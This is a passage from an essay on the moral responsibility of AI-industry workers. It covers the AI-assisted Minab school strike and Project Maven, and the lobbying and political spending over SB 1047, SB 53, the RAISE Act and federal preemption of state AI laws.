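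Reports conflict on what AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, an unreleased Pentagon review had reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm (IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The view that a human made the final call is the personal opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general.

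Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026)). This could be true even if Bloomberg is right, because software that works as designed will still recommend a school as a target if its data lists the school as a naval building. But the design itself could be poor. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, which might have caught this mistake.

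People also had chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development software to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

Nobody has shown publicly that Claude helped choose the school. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and that he said a human makes the final decision. He also said that using AI in the strike did not breach Anthropic's limits, according to Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, a repost from the Russian state broadcaster RT. If a person approved the strike, his claim about the limits is correct, but it shows only that they cover very little.

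Central Command received the investigation's findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg reported in October that officials meant to hold them back until after the November elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

### Whether there was a principal wrong

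Supplying a lawful government's armed forces is not wrong in itself. People have a right to be defended, and somebody has to make the equipment. Amodei has long argued that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies. On this view, a company may even have a duty to supply it, and if every scrupulous supplier refused, the military would buy from less scrupulous ones. Better software might also spare civilians by spotting a school that a tired analyst would miss. A salesperson who accepts this argument contributes to a wrong only if the customer does something wrong with the product.

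A strike that kills children is not always a wrong in this sense. The naval buildings beside the school were a lawful target, as Just Security explains, and an attacker can take every reasonable precaution and still be mistaken. But the evidence suggests that the military took much less care than that. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the strike violated the laws of war and could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

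In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that the school building was the intended point of impact rather than hit by a stray missile (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission described the state of mind as recklessness and the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*), so the finding does not mean that anyone set out to kill pupils. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

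The most plausible principal wrong is therefore attacking a building without properly checking what it was. Critics who think the whole war was unlawful can point to a much larger wrong, to which every supplier contributed, but they must then show that the supplier could have expected such a war when it signed the contract.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Nobody who negotiated a contract in 2024 could have foreseen that a missile would hit this particular school in 2026. Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that people who develop civilian AI are responsible for the uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But you aren't to blame if a hidden machine kills a stranger because you happened to take ten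 breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds.

Trusilo and Danks argue that AI developers bear more responsibility for how people use their products than a hammer manufacturer does, because AI can strengthen almost every other military technology, from missile design to combining sensor data, and the industry knows this. Palantir once demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on an open-source model from the research group EleutherAI, though there is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war. Trusilo and Danks also think a developer can reduce or remove this responsibility by taking precautions, such as testing what the model could do in a conflict and monitoring for such uses.

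The test of whether military use was foreseeable doesn't cover systems designed for military use, so it suits an engineer who trained Claude as a general model. It isn't needed for staff who sold Claude to defence agencies or adapted it for them, because military use was the purpose of the sale.

A company can foresee that an army will use its product in war without foreseeing a wrong, but this kind of wrong had happened before. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had relied on outdated maps, and three people died. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Although those figures measure object recognition in images and the mistake in Minab was about what a building was for, they were a public warning against trusting the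 system too much.

Large numbers make the kind of harm predictable even when no single instance is. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Suppose that old data leads to a strike on a civilian building once in every thousand targets. The chance of at least one such mistake on the first day is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At this invented error rate, about 13 such mistakes would be likely over the first month. A supplier can also reply that armies made these mistakes before they had AI, so only the difference the software makes should count against it. If the software doubled the number of strikes but halved the error rate, the number of mistakes would stay the same. This defence is fair if the supplier has evidence about the error rate. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without checking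 results afterwards nobody can tell whether the tools make things better or worse.

### The decisions in between

Each later decision reduces a supplier's proximity to the harm because it is another chance to prevent it, but only to the extent that someone is really deciding. Suppose four officers review a target based on wrong data. If each has an even chance of noticing, only about 6% of such mistakes get past all four. If each is so rushed that the chance falls to one in ten, about 66% do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Some of the work on the first day's targets was presumably done before the war, but a supplier that markets its product for its speed should expect hurried reviews.

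| Job | Decisions by others still to come | What the person could foresee | Power over the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract negotiator | How engineers adapt the model, how officers use it, whether to strike | Use in war, with some mistaken strikes | High before signing, low afterwards |
| Engineer who fits the system to the customer | How officers use it, whether to strike | The same, plus how officers might misread or over-trust it | High over the design, none over a strike |
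| Lab engineer who has never met the customer | All of these, and whether to sell to the military at all | Military use, at least once the company had announced it | Low alone |

The negotiator is further from the strike than the engineer who installs the system, but may have more influence over the strike. Since Anthropic cannot monitor Claude on a closed network, the negotiator has the best chance to require records of how officers use it, or a review after civilians die. A negotiator who asks for these terms and fails to get them has a better defence than one who never raises them.

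The engineer who installs the system resembles the consultants who install a regime's biometric database, who are co-principals in Lepora and Goodin's scheme. But that database was meant to track innocent people, whereas nobody designed Maven to hit schools. The engineer is a co-principal in targeting, most of which may be lawful, and a contributor to the reckless strike only if the design made it more likely, for example by leaving out any warning about old data. If CNN's sources are right, somebody did build in such warnings, and the officers who ignored them bear most of the blame for doing so. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. An engineer who knows this can propose those features unprompted.

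The lab engineer, who improved Claude for every customer, is the least to blame of the three. If nobody used Claude on this target, the engineer contributed nothing to this strike, though helping to equip a careless customer could still be wrong because of the risk.

In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) warns that dividing the work among designers, data engineers, officers and politicians lets all of them avoid responsibility. But blaming them all equally would mean blaming an engineer who never saw a warning as much as an officer who ignored it.

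### Google's staff and Project Maven

Lab engineers have more power over a contract when they act together. Google supplied software to analyse drone footage in the early days of Project Maven. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

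The employees changed Google's contract but did not stop the programme, because Palantir took over the work. Google also dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Its staff were still not to blame for what Maven did afterwards in the way they might have been if they had kept building it.

Staff who accept military work could ask for less than Google's employees did. For example, they could refuse to support a contract unless the customer records when officers use the model to select a target and lets an independent inspector read the records after a strike kills civilians. With such records, an inspector could say whether Claude had any part in the strike on Minab.

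## Policy staff and lobbyists: SB 1047 and the fight over state AI laws

A law can bind every lab at once, whereas Google's employees got only their own company out of one military contract. People who help defeat or rewrite a law may therefore affect AI more than many of the people who build it. Critics accuse the labs' policy staff and lobbyists of removing a check on reckless companies. On this view, the wrong they contribute to is whatever a company does that the law would have stopped, such as releasing a model without testing it properly.

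A lobbyist who defeats a safety law frees every company it would have covered, including the most careless. Lobbyists also usually share the intent behind their work more strongly than a cluster engineer does. Someone who campaigns against a bill is trying to make it fail, whereas the engineer may not care whether the lab ever builds superintelligence. But like tobacco lobbyists, they intend only the bill's failure, not the harm that may follow.

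### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Companies would have had to be able to shut their models down, take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe and send the attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The state could have sued companies that failed to do so. A catastrophe meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Each company would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing its models and managing their dangers.

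Four senior academics, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). They pointed out that it would not require companies to get a licence or permission to train a model.

The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Wiener amended it heavily on 15 August in response to advice from the industry, according to Bustamante. The assembly passed the new version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the senate approved it by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

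### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because it has the experts on biological and nuclear weapons and because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He also warned that engineers and companies might leave California.

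Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols. He thought enforcement was a federal job, not that the protocols would fail. He listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, none of which would have required a lab to do anything. By his description, they would back a federal safety institute, give researchers access to computing and train workers.

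In July, by contrast, Anthropic's state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote that the company would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. Anthropic (2024) wanted companies to publish their protocols and tell the truth about them, but did not want the state to decide what a protocol should contain. If a catastrophe then happened, a court would consider the quality of the company's protocol in deciding whether the company was liable. Dempsey's reason was that nobody yet knew which protocols worked. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to one product launch had uncovered many ambiguities.

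This is a fair point about detailed rules, but liability after the event is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. A company that can pay at most $50 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one. Critics of Anthropic also noted that the law punishes reckless driving even when nobody gets hurt.

The table shows what became of six of Anthropic's requests by the time Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August.

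| Anthropic's request | Result | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another agency received some of its powers | Depends on how competent the division would have been |
| Allow very few lawsuits before any harm occurs | Mostly granted, though the attorney general could still seek court orders | Weaker |
| Let the quality of a protocol affect liability | Granted | Stronger |
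| Drop identity checks on big customers of cloud computing | Refused | Weaker |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Refused | Weaker |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Refused | Weaker |

In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. Amodei described the new text as halfway between the original and what Anthropic had wanted. Critics think the company got more than half of what it wanted, and complain that it never formally asked Newsom to sign. Unlike the July letter, the August letter did not state a position in its subject line. Even so, Amodei told the governor that a frontier lab could comply with the bill, which undercut opponents who said that nobody could.

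About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta went further and backed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. An OpenAI engineer who signed had publicly rejected the company's position, so it would be hard to call them complicit in its lobbying.

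### Opposing, weakening, delaying and improving

These letters contain several kinds of lobbying that people often treat as one. OpenAI opposed the bill, which at least told legislators where the company stood. Most of Anthropic's requests would have weakened the bill, but some would have improved it. For example, Dempsey spotted wording that might have stopped outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. Employees improved the bill too. Legislators widened its whistleblower protections in June 2024, shortly after workers at Google and OpenAI published a letter about gaps in existing law (The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024)).

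Delay is harder to recognise, because a request to wait can sound reasonable. OpenAI's argument for federal rules was in effect a request to wait for Congress. Anthropic also thought federal rules would be better in theory, but it doubted that Congress would act in time, and more than two years later Congress still has not acted.

Someone who weakens a bill can reply that the weaker version is more likely to pass. Suppose a strong bill would prevent ten units of harm and has a 20% chance of becoming law, and so prevents two units on average. A version half as strong would prevent more harm on average only if its chance of becoming law were above 40%. The defence therefore depends on an honest estimate of the strong bill's chances, and a company that threatens to oppose that bill lowers them. In 2024 Wiener made the concessions on SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

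### Whether lobbying caused the veto

Newsom (2024) did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with people who said that California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that it would miss dangerous small models and impose strict standards on large ones doing harmless work.

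A politician's stated reasons are weak evidence of what persuaded him, since he may yield to pressure and then cite the most respectable argument. The bill's opponents applied a great deal of pressure. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Google and Meta sent letters of concern, as ThePrint reported, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still found "substantial problems".

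Influence on the text of a bill is easier to trace, by comparing what a company asked for with what changed and when. On 23 July Anthropic asked for the Frontier Model Division to be removed from the bill, and on 15 August Wiener removed it. Others may have asked for the same thing, but Anthropic's policy staff very probably had some effect. OpenAI's letter did not stop the legislature, since the Assembly passed the bill by three to one a week later.

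With so many opponents, the veto looks overdetermined. Suppose ten groups each had an independent 20% chance of persuading Newsom, and he would have signed the bill if none of them had. The chance of a veto was:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Without one of the groups, the chance of a veto would have been about 87%. Each group's centrality on Lepora and Goodin's measure is about 0.03, although the ten together were essential. These figures are invented, and Newsom might have vetoed the bill without any lobbying, which would lower each group's centrality further.

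A lobbyist who contributed little to the veto can still be blamed, since nobody in August 2024 knew what Newsom would do. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, the blame for sharing a purpose also does not decrease when the contribution is smaller. A lobbyist who wanted a necessary law to fail, and should have known it was necessary, keeps that part of the blame even if the veto was certain. An engineer with an equally small effect on a training run may have no such purpose.

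Arguments that fail to decide one bill can also shape the next.

### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. According to the California State Senate, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break it (Office of the Governor of California (2025)).

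Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The new law resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024, and it gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, as Dempsey had asked. But it lacks the rule on liability after a catastrophe, which he had called the core of the proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak protocols and face only public disapproval. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring companies to follow the protocols they publish, but it does little about a company that publishes a weak one.

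New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned labs from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027.

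Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the company's policy, had said the bill's fines posed a "real risk to smaller companies". The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, so his claim was at best misleading. Anthropic later supported the amended law.

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too. In September 2026 the sponsors of all three states' laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They evidently do not think their own laws are enough, since they urged the labs to negotiate a slower pace of development among themselves and let outsiders verify it. Their reason was that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

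### Attempts to override the states

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Amodei had publicly opposed the ten-year block.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that his December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president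 nor the commission has this power.

Delaying a law can lead to its defeat, as happened in Colorado. The state passed its AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the act, but no court had ruled. The privacy group says the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

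In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. On 19 November, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Her version has better prospects from January because Democrats won control of Congress in November, as reported in Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

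As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier AI, and the fight is over the wording of a bill. The labs differ less than they did in 2024. Anthropic prefers federal rules but supports state laws while Congress does nothing. OpenAI and Google asked the White House in March 2025 for federal rules that would override state ones. Later that year, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a lab as complying with state law if it followed comparable federal or European rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed the employees' statement asking Washington to develop ways of slowing AI down. Whether a lab supports floor preemption, which would let states keep stricter rules than the federal minimum, will be a good test of what it wants from federal law. A company that objects only to inconsistency has less to gain from abolishing the strictest rules than one that objects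 to the rules themselves.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Some AI executives and investors tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its largest donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

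A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future at most helped defeat a critic, without replacing him with an ally. Bores said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

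After that the funds mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. The most they spent on a competitive seat was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The number of winners a fund backed is a poor measure of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund whose methods the AI funds copied. Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Crypto and AI funds together backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve close races with a result (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes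 sideways*).

A fund that loses elections can still affect laws if legislators drop a bill for fear of becoming its next target, and outsiders would rarely see this happen. But the defeats should make the threat less frightening, and Trahan moved towards protecting stricter state laws two weeks after the vote.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and wealthy individuals gave to political groups, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. If that is the main wrong, Public First's election donors contribute to it too, and Anthropic's supporters can't answer the accusation by pointing to the content of the laws they want. Those donors don't contribute to the wrong if it is the defeat of necessary safety laws.

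### The drafter, the hired lobbyist and the donor

A policy employee who drafts amendments is close to the harm in one respect, because legislators may copy the wording straight into the law. The drafter usually understands the technology better than the legislators do and can foresee what a change would permit. Slipping in a loophole that they are unlikely to notice would be among the worst things a person in this job could do. Anthropic's July letter, by contrast, gave a reason for each request. The drafter also has some freedom, since a policy lead can tell executives that a request is indefensible and can decline to sign the letter.

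A hired lobbyist often knows less about AI than a lab's own policy staff and has other clients. Hired lobbyists are also often easy to replace, unless the committee's chair is a former colleague who trusts them. A lobbyist working for a fee may not care about the result, like Lepora and Goodin's doctor who sold the prescription. Such a lobbyist shares the lab's purpose less than an employee does, but is still responsible for what the work achieves.

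Donors have the least direct effect on any law, because Leading the Future's managers choose the races, voters choose the winners, and the winners vote on bills. But nobody tells donors to give, few people can give $25 million, and a person who gives that much presumably shares the fund's aim. If that aim is wrong, the largest donors probably deserve more blame than anyone who works for the fund.

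Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). According to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, employees' messages on the company's Slack led him to back down. Without drafting a bill or resigning, staff with no role in politics influenced what may have been the company's largest political decision that year.

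### The right to petition and the legislator's choice

The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and legislators need to hear from the people a law would affect. Without the labs' advice, SB 1047 might have obstructed the outside testing it was meant to encourage. But people can still be blamed for how they use that right. In 1961 the Supreme Court heard a case about railway companies that had run a deceptive publicity campaign to obtain laws against trucking companies. The justices called the deception reprehensible but ruled that it did not break antitrust law.

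Lobbyists can also say that the elected official decides. Newsom was free to sign SB 1047, so he is the person most responsible for the veto, and his choice reduces the lobbyist's proximity to whatever follows. But it excuses the lobbyist less than an independent choice would, because the lobbyist's job is to influence it. Suppose a mechanic who knows that a car's brakes are worn tells the driver they don't need checking. The driver decides whether to set off, but that hardly excuses the mechanic. Similarly, a lobbyist who misleads an official instead of giving accurate information takes away part of the official's ability to judge.

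### Sincere belief

The best defence for lobbying against a law is a sincere and reasonable belief that the law is bad. Informed people disagreed about SB 1047, and someone who sincerely thought it would drive research elsewhere without making anyone safer was right to oppose it. That person shared no wrongful aim, and if the belief was well founded, there was no wrong to contribute to.

Sincerity is hard to check from outside, but consistency is some evidence of it. Someone who objects to a state law because the matter is federal should work for a federal law with similar force. OpenAI's 2024 list of three undemanding bills was poor evidence that it was doing so, although its later endorsement of federal work on slowing AI is better evidence. A lobbyist who objects to a particular clause should drop the objection when legislators remove the clause. Policy staff should also make some effort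 to find out whether what they believe is true. They can ask their lab's evaluators what the tests found, which most legislators can't do, so policy staff have less excuse for being wrong about the danger.

### The adversary's role

Lobbyists, like trial lawyers, can say that they only have to argue one side, because their opponents argue the other and the contest produces better decisions than either side would alone. Arthur Applbaum examines this defence at length in *Ethics for Adversaries*, where he uses the example of the executioner of Paris to test what a profession can excuse.

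He grants that an adversarial system can be justified, but denies that this justifies everything an adversary does. One mistake is to excuse an act by renaming it. A lawyer who persuades a jury of something the lawyer knows is false may call it zealous advocacy, but it is still deception, because a profession's rules can add a new description of an act without removing the old one. Another mistake is to treat the contest as a game. Boxers may hit each other because both agreed to fight, but the people a dangerous model might harm have not agreed to let lobbyists mislead the legislators who protect them.

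The defence also depends on how fair the contest is. In court, both sides get a hearing, a judge excludes improper evidence, and a defendant who cannot afford a lawyer gets one. A legislature guarantees much less. Lobbyists can meet members in private, where nobody corrects them, and one side may have far more money. The contest over SB 1047 was fairer than most, since leading scientists and 120 lab employees argued for the bill in public. A lobbyist who opposed the bill openly, with true claims, could reasonably rely on those supporters to argue the other side.

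Scientists on the other side can't correct a lobbyist's claim when only the lab has the facts. A lab's unpublished tests might show that its model can help someone make a weapon, while its lobbyist tells a committee that such risks are speculative. If the lobbyist knows of the tests, that is deception, and the job of arguing one side does not excuse it.
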